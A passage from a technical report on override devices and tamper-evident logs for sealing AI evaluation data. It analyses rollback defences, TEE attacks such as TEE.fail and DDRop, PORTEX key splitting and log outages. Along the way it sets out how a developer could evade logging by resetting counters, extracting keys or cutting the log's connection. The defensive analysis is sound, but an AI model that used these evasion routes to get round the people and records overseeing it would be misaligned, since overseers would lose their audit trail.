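Ariadne, published by Strackx and Piessens in 2016, prevents this by advancing the counter twice after a crash. In the example, the counter would go from 41 to 43 when the device restarted in step 2, so the leftover copy numbered 42 could never match it. Burke and colleagues use the same rule and report that Ariadne's designers proved it necessary.

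Ariadne was also designed to use as little non-volatile memory as possible, since this memory keeps its contents without power but can wear out. An earlier system, Memoir, keeps a chain of hashes of all past requests in ordinary storage and the latest hash in a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip found in many computers. Only one exact state can match that hash, but about half of the hash's bits change with every update. Ariadne instead stores a counter, numbered so that each update changes only one bit, the fewest that could distinguish a new state from the old one. Ordinary binary numbering can change more, as when going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) changes four bits.

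Both systems require trust in a single chip. If someone can reset the chip's memory, an old state will pass as the current one. Angel and colleagues note that the system stops working if the chip or its machine fails.

### The limits of hardware counters

Angel and colleagues list several problems with the counters that TEEs have offered. Each increment takes 80 to 250 milliseconds, which allows only about four to twelve updates a second. The counters can also wear out in a few days, presumably under constant use. Someone can often reset them by removing the battery that powers a computer's basic settings or by reinstalling the TEE's software. Each counter is also tied to one machine, so a program that crashes can't restart on another machine and continue from the same number.

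According to Burke and colleagues, early versions of Intel's SGX included trusted counters, but Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV do not. Designers who use TDX or SEV have to add a TPM, a hardware security module or a counter service that runs on other machines.

### ROTE and Nimble: memory on several machines

A counter service keeps the latest number or state on several machines, so an operator who wants to roll back one device must also subvert most of the group. ROTE, published in 2017, spreads its counters over a group of machines with TEEs, and its trusted part has only about 1,100 lines of code. However, Angel and colleagues report that ROTE can't readmit a restarted machine or replace a failed one, so each failure brings the group closer to losing its majority.

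Nimble was designed to solve that problem with an append-only ledger that other programs can use to check whether their saved state is current. It keeps the ledger's contents in ordinary cloud storage, which users don't have to trust. Small programs called endorsers run in TEEs on separate machines, usually three, and each endorser keeps the latest entry of every ledger in its protected memory.

Angel and colleagues don't discuss override devices, but their general method would work like this:

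1. The device receives a valid request and works out its new state, including the new root hash. It signs that state together with the next position in its Nimble ledger, which is 42, and saves the result.
2. It asks Nimble to add a hash of the state at position 42. Each endorser agrees only if its own latest entry is at position 41, and signs the result.
3. The device decrypts the file after it has matching signatures from at least two of the three endorsers.
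4. When the device restarts, it sends Nimble a new random number. At least two endorsers sign the latest entry together with that number, and the device checks that its saved state matches the entry.

A device restored to the 90-entry root hash would detect that its state belonged to position 40 and that the ledger had since advanced, so the device would refuse to continue. As in Ryan's protocol, the random number prevents the reuse of an old answer.

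The rule about positions also applies to cloned devices. If two copies of the device both try to add an entry at position 42, only one can get signatures from two of the three endorsers, and the other can't decrypt. This is because any two pairs of endorsers have at least one member in common, and that endorser accepts only one entry per position.

A crash between saving the state and updating the ledger causes less trouble than it does with a counter. When the device restarts, it finds its saved state one position ahead of the ledger and resends the missing entry. If the first message was delayed rather than lost, Nimble still accepts only one of the two. Leftover copies of the state are also harmless, because the ledger records which state belongs at position 42, not just the number.

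An endorser has no command for returning to an earlier state, and it never resumes after a crash. A restarted endorser generates a new key pair, and users reject its signatures because the new key isn't on their list. The cloud provider can therefore stop the service but, if the TEEs work as intended, can't pass off old data as current. Angel and colleagues proved this for the core protocol with Dafny, a program that checks mathematical proofs about software.

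Because endorsers never resume, the provider needs a way to replace them. Before a replacement, the old endorsers sign their final state, name their successors and erase their signing keys. The new endorsers start work only after checking that:

- a majority of the old endorsers have stopped
- a majority of the new ones have loaded the same state
- this state includes every entry that those old endorsers had accepted

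The service pauses during the change. Replacing three endorsers took 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million.

Nimble's everyday speed depends mostly on the storage behind it. With a fast in-memory store, it handled about 50,000 requests a second with a median delay of less than 2.5 milliseconds, but this was a best case because the store kept only one copy of the data. With Azure Table, a cloud database that keeps copies in more than one region, Nimble could add about 2,600 entries a second. The median delay was 30 to 40 milliseconds, but the slowest requests sometimes took up to two seconds.

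Angel and colleagues also compared the amount of code that users have to trust:

| System | Lines of trusted code | Can replace failed machines? |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 1,100 | No |
| Nimble | 2,300 | Yes |
| Narrator | 5,100 | No |
| TEEMS | 11,000 | No |
| Confidential Consortium Framework | 55,500 | Yes |

They warn that the systems use different programming languages and styles, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, a safety body could realistically ask an expert to read 2,300 lines. CORDE's prototype ledger runs on the Confidential Consortium Framework, which would take much longer to read, partly because it does much more than detect rollbacks.

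### When the remembering machines restart too

Nimble avoids restoring an endorser from disk, but other systems let a machine restart and rejoin its group, even though its disk may contain an old state. Keshavarzi and colleagues report that it is fundamentally unsafe for the machine to recover by simply asking the others for their data and adopting the newest version it receives. They also found serious errors in some published recovery methods.

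They worked out how many machines a group needs to store a value reliably if some of them may crash or roll back. The value could be the device's latest root hash. The answer depends on three limits:

- *k* is the number of faulty machines, which either roll back, crash for good, or keep crashing and restarting.
- *r* is the number of those faulty machines that roll back.
- *b* is the number of otherwise healthy machines that crash at least once but eventually stay up without rolling back.

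The group needs at least 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1 machines. If one machine may fail and none rolls back, three are enough. If the faulty machine may roll back and one healthy machine may restart, the group needs four. If the faulty machine may roll back but no healthy machine ever restarts, three are enough.

The last case works because a machine stops answering requests to read the stored value once it has restarted, since it can't determine whether its data is current. It can still accept new values. The machines that have never restarted answer from memory, so nobody needs to trust a disk. Each restart leaves one fewer machine to answer, so the group must be large enough to cope with all the restarts.

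A group that runs for years can't rely on a fixed limit on restarts, since every machine will eventually need an update. For such groups, Keshavarzi and colleagues designed TEE-Rex, an algorithm that lets a restarted machine rebuild its data from the others and resume its full role. Any number of machines may roll back over time if crashes are not too frequent. TEE-Rex needs neither permanent storage nor a hardware counter. The minimum group size is *d* + *c* + 1, where *d* is the number of machines that never return to stable operation after crashing and *c* is the number that crash at least once. For example, if three machines crash and one of them is lost for good, the group needs at least five machines.

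When crashes become too frequent, TEE-Rex may stop responding, but it doesn't return a wrong answer. An override device with this behavior could delay access in an emergency, but it would not lose the record of an override.

Storing a single value doesn't protect against clones, though. Two copies of the device could both read the latest root hash, write a new one, and decrypt before either detected the other. The group would need something like Nimble's rule that only one entry can occupy each position.

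### Pirateship: when a type of hardware fails

All these groups rely on their TEEs working correctly. A newly discovered flaw in one type of chip could affect every machine that uses that chip, and a majority of compromised machines can agree on a false history. *Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves et al., 2026) describes a ledger that limits how much of its log such an attack can undo.

Pirateship groups machines into platforms, such as all the machines with AMD chips in one region, and assumes that an attacker who compromises one machine may compromise its whole platform. The ledger gives each entry up to two levels of confirmation. A *committed* entry survives ordinary crashes but can be lost if a platform is compromised. An *audited* entry also survives the compromise of up to a chosen number of platforms.

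The difference is how many machines must vote for an entry. Suppose there are seven machines, and two may be compromised and two may fail to respond. Four votes commit an entry. But two groups of four may share only one machine, and if that machine is compromised, it can vote for two conflicting entries at the same position. Auditing normally takes five votes, because any two groups of five share at least three machines. At most two of those are compromised, so at least one is honest and will not vote for both entries.

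An audit usually takes two such rounds of voting, so that the decision also survives a change of leader (the machine that proposes new entries). One round is enough if all seven machines vote. Pirateship collects these votes in the background from messages the machines would send anyway, and each vote also covers all earlier entries. Auditing therefore never lags behind committing by more than a fixed amount. An attacker who compromises one platform can undo only the entries in that gap, whereas in earlier systems the whole log would be at risk.

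The system needs at least 2(*c* + *f*_live) + *f*_safe + 1 machines, where *c* is the number that may crash, *f*_safe is the number that may be compromised without corrupting the log, and *f*_live is the number that may be compromised without stopping it. If each machine runs on a different platform, two are enough to protect the log's history from one compromise, though either could then halt the service. Four are needed to keep the service running as well.

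In tests with seven machines, Pirateship committed up to 345,000 small transactions a second. A simpler ledger that fully trusts its TEEs reached 520,000 with five machines. Pirateship was about 1.9 times as fast as Engraft, which protects each machine against disk rollback by making it store essential data with the other machines before voting. In two sample applications, waiting for an audit took about 1.7 times as long as waiting for a commit.

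Mishra and colleagues also made the leader send conflicting entries to two halves of the group. Both halves kept committing entries for a few seconds, but auditing stopped almost at once. The machines then chose a new leader, discarded one branch and returned to normal about ten seconds after the attack began. The discarded entries had been committed, and anyone holding receipts for them would have believed they were permanent.

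The device should therefore decrypt nothing until the override record has been audited. If it waited only for a commit, the record could be on the branch that the machines discarded, and the engineers would already have the file. The extra delay would hardly matter, since overrides happen only a few times a year.

Pirateship's guarantee also depends on how well the operator judges which platforms are independent. Machines in different regions may share a software library, and a flaw in that library could compromise them all. Auditing protects only the ledger, so it would not help if the secrets leaked from the override device.

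### Restoring a system for good reasons

Sometimes an administrator has to restore an earlier state because an update has failed or someone has damaged the data. Most defences against rollback would reject this as an attack. Burke and colleagues designed REBOUND to allow and record restorations that a policy permits.

REBOUND never moves its counter or its log backwards. If version 7 of a program is faulty and the administrator wants version 5, REBOUND creates version 8 with the same contents as version 5. A trusted component called the reference monitor handles the request:

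1. It records the request in the audit log.
2. It checks that version 5 is in the system's history and that nobody has marked it as unsuitable.
3. It adds version 8, with a note that its contents came from version 5.
4. It records that the operation is complete, calculates a new root hash and seals this with the next counter value.

Until the last step is complete, version 7 remains the official one. A crash therefore can't leave the system with half its files restored.

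An administrator can permanently bar a version, such as one with a security flaw, by adding a marker called a tombstone. A single root hash covers the tombstones, the version history and the audit log. If the version history were sealed separately, an attacker who controlled the storage could present an old copy of it, with its genuine seal, from before the tombstone was added.

When Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND with GitLab CI, a service for building and releasing software, it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the build time of complex ones. Looking up part of the history took less than 13 milliseconds after 100 releases. With REBOUND, a dishonest administrator can still order a harmful restoration but can't hide it.

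The parties should treat the override device's software differently from its memory of past overrides. Restoring an earlier version of the software may be sensible, as long as that version still contains the logging check. But no one should be able to restore an earlier root hash or list of used request numbers. An earlier root hash is never useful, because a device that is behind the log can catch up with a consistency proof. The device should also record each software restoration in the override log, where the safety body will see it.

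The parties also need a plan for losing the memory. If a majority of Nimble's endorsers crash, no one can produce a valid signature, and the ledger stops for good. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers save the latest entries from time to time. After a disaster, the customer and the provider can compare their copies and start a new ledger from the newest genuine copy. The provider can't do this unless the customer asks for it.

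In the scenario, that decision should require both the developer and the safety body. A developer that had just secretly used the override would have a reason to cause a disaster deliberately and propose restoring a copy from the day before. The safety body could protect itself by requiring the device to send it each new signed root hash before decrypting, so that its copy of the hash was always up to date. Burke and colleagues face a similar problem when several saved states are plausible after a crash, and they leave the choice to administrators and future research.

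### Choosing a remedy

A hardware counter is fast and durable enough for an override device that is used a few times a year. The engineers wouldn't notice a quarter-second delay. If wearing out in "a few days" means three days of continuous use, the counter would last for roughly a million updates or more, or thousands of years at one override a day. A counter in a TPM or hardware security module, with Ariadne's rule for crashes, is a simple and suitable choice if an independent party hosts the device. It also works without a network connection.

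If the developer hosts the device, as it does in the scenario, it could remove a battery or reinstall software, and it is the party with a reason to do so. Three Nimble-style endorsers would then be better, one each at the developer, the safety body and the university. They would add a delay of a fraction of a second, and the developer couldn't reset the majority by tampering with its own machine. But the device could decrypt only when at least two of the three endorsers were reachable. The parties would also want a spare endorser ready, since two permanent failures would stop the device until they agreed on how to restore it.

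A hardware counter is too slow to update for every entry in a busy ledger. CORDE's ledger committed hundreds of declarations a second in tests, while a counter allows at most about twelve updates a second. One update could cover a large batch, but a rollback could then remove any entries that the counter didn't yet cover. Angel and colleagues accepted a small risk of this kind when they adapted the Hadoop file system to use Nimble. They recorded the file system's state after every 100 operations, which left the latest changes unprotected for tens of milliseconds at full speed. An override record shouldn't be exposed to that risk, so the ledger would have to protect it immediately instead of waiting for a full batch.

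Nimble suits a busy ledger if its users trust the TEEs and want to check as little code as possible. Pirateship is better if they want the history to survive a flaw in one type of chip and can run machines on several independent platforms. A ledger built on Pirateship could accept routine entries as soon as they are committed and make each override wait for its audit.

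## Compromised hardware: side channels and the PORTEX design

Defences against rollback keep a device's record of past overrides up to date, but they don't keep its keys secret. If the developer in the scenario could copy the decryption key out of the override device, the developer could decrypt the test questions on an ordinary laptop without changing the device's root hash, its counter or the log.

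A key can leak through a side channel, which is information that a calculation accidentally reveals through its physical behaviour. For example, if a program takes slightly longer when a digit of the key is 1 than when it is 0, someone who times it often enough may be able to work out the key. Power use and the order in which a program reads memory can also reveal secrets. The guarantees of CORDE and Google's private analytics don't cover side channels.

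Other attacks read or change protected memory directly, using equipment attached to the machine or a flaw in the processor. These are not strictly side channels, but their effect on log-before-act also depends on which key the attacker obtains.

### Three kinds of leaked key

Anyone with a leaked decryption key can decrypt without ever creating an entry in the public log. The safety body could learn of the leak only from other evidence, such as its questions appearing in the developer's training data when the log contains no request to open them.

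A chip's attestation key signs its reports of what software it is running, so someone with a leaked key can make unapproved software pass as approved. In the earlier example, a key service released file keys only to a maintenance program that the parties had registered in March. An attacker could forge an attestation that identifies a file-copying program as that maintenance program, and the copying program would receive the same keys. The log would still contain only the approved program's entry. If the key service also logged each release, the log would record the release but name the wrong program.

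The developer could also forge an attestation before the safety body had encrypted anything. It could vouch for an override device that didn't exist and supply a public key whose matching private key it already held. Its own software would then answer every later check, and the log could look perfect.

A log-signing key signs root hashes or receipts, so anyone who obtains a leaked one can put genuine signatures on a false history. This is the only one of the three losses that the public log can help reveal, because the false history conflicts with the true one. Someone who looks up a forged receipt will find no matching entry, and two different signed root hashes for the same number of entries are lasting evidence of a problem. But somebody has to compare them, and nobody can tell from the signatures whether the log keeper cheated or a thief used its key. CORDE's users are more exposed to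 this loss because they rely on the ledger's key and don't compare their views of the log.

Ryan's device doesn't depend on the log keeper's signature, but it has its own signing key, *sk*. A developer with a copy of *sk* could sign whatever root hash the safety body expected to see.

### Findings on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported serious weaknesses in all three companies' confidential-computing products. The companies fixed some of them and said others were outside their threat models, the sets of attacks the products are designed to stop.

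Two findings fit the strict definition of a side channel:

- **TDXRay:** Researchers reported that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from virtual machines protected by Intel TDX. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), software inside the TEE can prevent this by following the company's guidance, while AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as already known and out of scope for its own products.
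- **PowerHooK:** Researchers used software on the host to extract secrets, including parts of an encryption key, from the power use of AMD's SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, and AMD called this another way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

AMD recommends constant-time programming, in which a program's running time doesn't depend on its secrets. This is realistic for an override device that only checks two proofs and decrypts a file, but it would be much harder for a service that runs a language model.

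Several other attacks require access to the machine itself:

- **WireTap and Battering RAM:** Two research teams with direct access to the hardware showed that they could attack data protected by Intel's SGX, including attestation keys, and Intel said this was outside the protection it offers and that it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice.
- **TEE.fail:** This attack defeats newer Intel and AMD protections after a few minutes of physical access, combined with control of the operating system, as Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason.
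- **DDRop:** De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used brief physical access and control of the host's software to read protected virtual machines and forge attestations on Intel TDX, with more limited effects on AMD SEV-SNP. Both companies placed the attack outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.
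- **Memory aliasing:** Attackers with administrator rights and access to the motherboard could read or alter virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* again rules out mitigations.
- **AMD's security processor:** Someone with physical access might be able to run their own code on the chip that supports SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also puts this outside the threat model but lists fixes that the company released anyway as an extra precaution.

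The TEE.fail researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, say their attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. That attestation relies on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so an AI service that runs its model on an Nvidia chip is also exposed to that processor's weaknesses.

The remaining attacks need no physical access:

- **Fabricked:** A malicious cloud host could read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP and forge their attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.
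- **Mior:** A host could do the same by a different route, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports, if it controlled the software that runs the virtual machines and the computer's startup software.
- **Skyfall:** A host that controlled only the software running the virtual machines could read their data, according to Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*.
- **Stack pointer corruption:** A malicious host could corrupt part of a protected virtual machine's working memory, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* reports that the company has released mitigations.

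These are researchers' demonstrations, and none of them involved an override device. But they show that an operator can sometimes defeat hardware meant to keep the operator out. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel attestation containing nonsensical software measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

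Intel and AMD don't promise to protect the device from someone who can open the server. This is also a problem for the safety body, because in the scenario that person works for the developer.

### PORTEX: a new key for each ciphertext

In *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (2023), Li, Li and colleagues, including Ryan, designed PORTEX to limit and reveal the damage from a compromised TEE. They believe it is the first accountable decryption scheme to consider compromised TEEs.

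They start by defining ideal accountable decryption. The person who encrypts the data sets a policy, such as permitting decryption only between 3 pm and 5 pm. A judge later compares the log with the policy and penalises violations. Two properties must hold:

- **Non-repudiation:** A requester who breaks the policy cannot escape the penalty.
- **Non-frameability:** Nobody can make a requester who followed the policy appear guilty.

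A requester who can decrypt on a private computer can simply withhold the evidence, so the practical version adds a trustee to control the keys and record the requests. If the trustee is honest, its keys must work and its evidence must match what happened. If the trustee may be compromised, Li and colleagues require two further properties:

- **Compromise-security:** The compromised trustee cannot read the data.
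- **Compromise-awareness:** Users have some chance of detecting the compromise.

One proposed use is an emergency override. A dentist treating an emergency patient could open medical records that are normally off limits, and an auditor would later check whether the dentist had a legitimate reason.

PORTEX uses identity-based encryption, in which a sender encrypts a message using a master public key and the recipient's identity, such as an email address. A key generator holds the matching master private key and uses it to calculate the recipient's private key. PORTEX adds a random serial number to the identity for each ciphertext. The recipient learns this number only when the ciphertext arrives, and each private key decrypts only ciphertexts made with its number.

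The trustee has two parts. The key generator runs in a TEE, and a log manager runs outside it with its own signing key. The process is as follows:

1. The safety body encrypts a file using the engineer's identity and a new serial number.
2. The engineer chooses two secret random numbers and calculates a commitment, a value that fixes the numbers without revealing them. The engineer signs the identity and serial number and sends everything except the secret numbers to the log manager.
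3. The log manager checks the signature and logs the identity, serial number, time and signature. It signs the resulting inclusion and consistency proofs together with the commitment, and passes them to the key generator.
4. The key generator checks the log manager's signature, compares the old root hash with the one it has stored, and verifies both proofs. If everything is valid, it stores the new root hash and calculates a partial key from the master private key and the commitment.
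5. The engineer combines the partial key with the secret numbers to make the complete key, and decrypts the file.

The log entry records who asked, for which ciphertext and when, but not why. An override record would also need a reason.

Unlike Ryan's device, PORTEX releases keys to requesters, but each key opens only one ciphertext.

### What the split key protects

The key generator's partial key cannot open the file without the engineer's secret numbers. An attacker who exploited a hardware flaw to steal the partial key while the TEE was preparing it would still need those numbers.

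The master private key, which Li and colleagues call *x*, is much more valuable. An attacker with *x* can choose new numbers to replace the engineer's secret ones and make a different key that opens the same ciphertext. Li and colleagues accept this when they describe how to recognise such a key. It also follows from their formulas that anyone with *x* can decrypt a file without making a key for it. Yet elsewhere in the paper they claim that even an attacker with full control of *x* has a negligible chance of decrypting a file. Their proof shows only that the attacker can't recover the engineer's secret numbers.

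A leak of *x* would therefore be as damaging as a leak of *dk* from Ryan's device, because anyone holding *x* could open every file without creating a log entry. The split protects individual partial keys, but the scheme is not compromise-secure if the master private key leaks.

The proof also assumes that the TEE still runs its program as written, so it covers a "compromised" TEE only in the sense that the TEE's secrets have leaked. Someone who can alter the program could remove the log check.

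### Detection by inspectors

Li and colleagues' second defence uses inspectors who pose as ordinary users. One kind encrypts data and another requests keys, so together they can test the trustee without warning. In what the paper calls deterministic detection, an inspector compares the trustee's response with the log:

| What the inspector receives | What the log contains | What the trustee has done |
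|---|---|---|
| Evidence and a working key | No such evidence | Forged the evidence |
| Evidence and a key that doesn't work | The evidence | Forged the key |
| A working key but no evidence | No entry | Suppressed the evidence |
| Evidence but no key | The entry | Withheld the key |

A mismatch shows that something went wrong with that request, although a network failure could also explain a missing key. Each test covers only the inspector's own request, so a trustee that breaks the rules only for one accomplice will pass every test.

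Inspectors are most useful when the trustee handles many requests and can't tell which are tests. Overrides in the scenario happen a few times a year, and only a few named engineers can request them. The parties could hold unannounced drills in which one of those engineers opens a dummy file. A drill would reveal a broken logging check or an override that no longer worked, but not a copy of *x* on someone's laptop.

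Probabilistic detection is meant to catch keys that the trustee generates secretly. Each complete key contains the sum of a random number chosen by the TEE and one of the requester's secret numbers. The trustee doesn't know the requester's number, so a key it makes alone will almost certainly contain a different sum. If an inspector finds a second working key for the same ciphertext, the different sum is evidence that the trustee made it. The judge would first have to rule out a second logged request, since an honest requester who asks twice also receives two different keys.

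Li and colleagues prove that the two sums have a negligible chance of matching. The comparison is therefore reliable once someone has found the illicit key, but the proof does not cover the chance of finding it. A thief has no reason to show anyone the key and can delete it after use. If the thief uses *x* to decrypt the file directly, there is no key to find. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detection of this kind is not guaranteed.

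The safety body might have more success looking for leaked contents. It could encrypt decoy questions that it had never used or shown to anyone, then check later whether the developer's model appeared to have been trained on them. If the model had been trained on them and the log contained no request for them, they must have leaked by a route that bypassed the log. This test would not show whether the hardware was at fault, and it would miss the leak if the developer read the questions without using them in training.

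PORTEX also needs a better defence against split views. If the log manager showed the key generator and the judge different branches of the log, an inspector whose own request appeared on both would not notice. Ryan's device signs its current root hash for users, but PORTEX's published steps don't include this. Adding it would let the judge check which branch the key generator was following.

An honest log manager would have a better chance of noticing if someone stole its signing key. Once the thief gave the key generator a private branch of the log, the log manager's next request would fail because its old root hash would no longer match the stored one.

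### Measured speed

Li and colleagues tested PORTEX on an Intel Xeon server with SGX. They report that with 300,000 log entries, decryption took 5.5 milliseconds and identifying a malicious decryptor took 69 milliseconds. In separate measurements, the slowest check for a compromised TEE took about 3.5 milliseconds.

The first figure appears to leave out much of the work of requesting a key. In the paper's detailed measurements, five steps each took longer than 5.5 milliseconds, including the step where the requester verifies and opens the reply, which took 17.9 milliseconds. All the steps from request to decrypted file add up to roughly 65 milliseconds, which would still be fast enough for an emergency.

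The 69-millisecond figure is the time to search the log for a request that broke the policy, so it applies only to decryptions that the log contains. The 3.5-millisecond figure is the time to run one check after an inspector has the necessary evidence. It doesn't measure how long a compromise might go unnoticed, which could be years.

Anyone building PORTEX today would also have to choose a different TEE before long. Intel plans to end SGX after its Diamond Rapids processors, although it will support existing machines into the early 2030s, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* in Tom's Hardware. Intel's replacement, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine instead of a selected part of a program, so a PORTEX key generator on TDX would probably have more software to review around its master private key.

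### When the requester controls the hardware

Splitting the key relies on the requester and the trustee having different interests. A doctor requesting a patient's record has no obvious reason to help an outside key service cheat, and the service has no use for a partial key that only the doctor can complete.

In the scenario, the developer employs the requesters and hosts the hardware. If the developer could make the TEE issue partial keys without checking the log, its engineers could complete the keys with their own secret numbers and decrypt the test questions. Inspectors' requests could still be handled normally and appear in the log. As with the colluding trustees discussed earlier, the ciphertext itself does not enforce logging.

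Giving the safety body half of each key would prevent this, but then the engineers could not open the activity record while the safety body's staff were asleep. The parties would do better to let someone else host the hardware, or to divide the master private key among several trustees.

### Changing keys regularly

Key rotation, or replacing keys at regular intervals, limits how much data one leaked key can decrypt. If the parties change the device's key every month, a thief who copies the June key can read only files encrypted in June. The device has to generate each new key independently, or one stolen secret might reveal the other keys.

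Rotating keys can't protect data that a thief has already copied. If the developer kept the encrypted test questions from June and later obtained the June key, a new key in July would make no difference. The safety body would have to retire those questions. Deleting old keys from the device would prevent their later theft, but the engineers couldn't open old parts of the activity record unless the device had re-encrypted them.

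PORTEX changes keys for every ciphertext, but all those keys depend on the same master private key. Li and colleagues describe no procedure for replacing it. If the master key were replaced, the safety body would need the new master public key, and the hardware would have to keep the old private key for as long as anyone might need older files.

Replacing a leaked attestation key gives little protection if whoever extracted it can get at the machine again. The manufacturer also can't revoke the old key until it learns of the leak. Replacing a log-signing key works better if witnesses have saved the earlier root hashes. Readers can then reject new signatures made with the old key, and a thief can't invent an earlier history that conflicts with the witnesses' copies.

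### Who has the machine

Because many of these attacks require physical access, the location of the override device matters as much as its software. Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says an owner can show which machines it controls by identifying its platform certificates during attestation. The safety body could use this to check that the device was at the university and not in the developer's data centre.

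Ordinary attestation doesn't provide that assurance, because it identifies the software and the type of hardware but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers could divert an attested connection from a genuine server to a compromised machine without the user noticing. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The weakness affected systems including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. In the scenario, the safety body might verify the device at the university but send its files to another machine.

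If a third party holds the device, that party's staff could still tamper with it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders among the ways someone could get brief access to a server. The parties could reduce these risks by buying the machine without revealing its purpose, inspecting it together, and requiring two people from different organisations to be present whenever anyone opens it.

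A locked room is also not enough if the developer can manage the server remotely. Mior, for example, requires control of the machine's startup software and the software that runs its virtual machines, but no physical access. The university would have to control the administrator accounts and software updates as well as the room. The developer needs only a connection for submitting requests and receiving decrypted files.

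If the safety body hosted the device instead, it would have the best opportunity to extract the key to the developer's model weights.

### Hardware from different vendors

Dividing the key among trustees with different types of hardware makes it less likely that one flaw will expose enough shares to decrypt a file. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for services whose developers want to spread trust without depending on one chip maker. Each trustee runs the same published program in a TEE and keeps a log of every version it has run. Users can compare the trustees' attestations and logs to check that every trustee runs the expected program.

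If the five trustees in the 3-of-5 example use only two types of hardware, at least three of them must share a type, so a single flaw could expose enough shares to decrypt every file. If they use three types, divided two, two and one, a flaw in any one type exposes at most two shares. Dauterman and colleagues warn that a system with many trustees will have to reuse hardware types because there are so few vendors.

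A single attack can also work against several brands. TEE.fail works against both Intel and AMD processors, and Nvidia's attestation depends on those processors. If the five trustees used two Intel machines, two AMD machines and one hardware security module, an attack on both processor brands could expose four shares. However, an attacker using TEE.fail would need physical access to at least three of those four machines. That would be difficult if the trustees kept them in separate buildings, but easy if all five rented space in the developer's data centre.

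The attacks that need only control of the host's software could spread faster, particularly if one administrator managed several trustees' machines. Dauterman and colleagues stress that a developer who rents servers from different cloud companies but keeps the administrator passwords is still a single point of attack. The university, the charity and the key-custody firm should each control their own server.

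The design is also vulnerable if all five trustees run the same code, because one bug in the logging check could make every trustee release its share without a valid proof, whatever hardware it uses. Dauterman and colleagues don't claim to prevent this, but they suggest separate implementations or formal verification. They also warn that a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor in an update, so the most sensitive systems might have to give up updates.

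The extra computing time is small. The prototype took 15.8 milliseconds to produce one trustee's share of a joint signature inside a TEE with additional isolation, and 10.2 milliseconds without either protection. The larger expense for the developer and the safety body would be paying several organisations to run and guard their own machines, and paying programmers to write the logging check more than once.

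## What happens when the log cannot be reached

Dividing a key among several organisations makes it harder to steal, but more machines and connections, including the log, then have to work during an emergency. A strict log-before-act rule blocks the override if the log or the network fails, or if the log loses its quorum, the minimum number of machines that must agree on a new entry.

The emergency itself may make the log unreachable. A power cut could stop the log as well as the sealed system. Engineers who see data going to an unknown address might sensibly disconnect the whole data centre from the internet, which would also cut them off from the log.

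An opponent could exploit either policy. If the device refuses to work without the log, a thief who is copying data out of the sealed system can block the investigation by disabling the log. If the device makes an exception during outages, anyone who wants to avoid the log can cause an outage. The developer, which hosts the device, could do so by unplugging a cable. The device can't distinguish an unplugged cable from a failed log because it receives no answer in either case.

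Mishra and colleagues point out that whoever hosts a ledger's machines can stop it by not passing on requests. Cloud companies can also crash machines, or reorder messages while the network appears healthy. Many cloud ledgers therefore protect their history against a malicious host but don't try to stay available.

### A two-hour outage

Suppose the public log is down from 1 am to 3 am. At 1:15 am the engineers notice the suspicious traffic and want to open the activity record. The developer and the safety body could have set up the override device to respond in any of four ways. The published designs don't address this situation, so applying them to it is an inference.

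| The device's response | Record when it decrypts | Who could suppress the record | How long this could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse until the log returns | None, because it decrypts nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Accept a signed promise of later inclusion | The log keeper's promise | The log keeper, if nobody produces the promise | Until the promised deadline, or indefinitely if only the engineers have the promise |
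| Accept receipts from three of five witnesses | The full request, held by at least three witnesses | Every witness that holds it, acting together | Until an honest witness reports it |
| Act on a local sealed entry | An entry inside the device | The developer, by destroying or restoring the device | Until the safety body next checks the device |

### Refusing

CORDE keeps the data inside the service if its ledger can't commit a declaration, so a two-hour ledger outage would stop every disclosure for two hours.

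An outage can also be permanent. If crashes destroy so much of the CORDE ledger's protected memory that it can't regain a quorum, the provider starts a new ledger with a new key pair instead of rebuilding the old log, according to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. Users who ask for their old records then get an error. Future versions could keep a copy for each user or a read-only archive.

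Whether refusal is acceptable depends on what the engineers can do without an override. In the scenario, they can disconnect the sealed system or switch it off, which stops the leak without showing them anything confidential. They can then wait until 3 am to read the activity record. A doctor with an unconscious patient can't stop the emergency and wait in this way. The parties should let the engineers stop the system without waiting for the log, as long as stopping it doesn't erase the activity record.

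Strict refusal can also tempt people to keep a spare key in case the log fails. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper promoting their own approach to data access, argue that emergency accounts with permanent privileges help cause the incidents they are meant to solve. Their main example, a breach at Microsoft, began with an old test account, so it is better evidence about forgotten privileges than about emergency access. They recommend giving emergency accounts no privileges until several people approve a request, making access expire soon afterward, and sending alerts immediately. In a network outage, though, the alerts might not reach anyone either.

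### Accepting a signed promise

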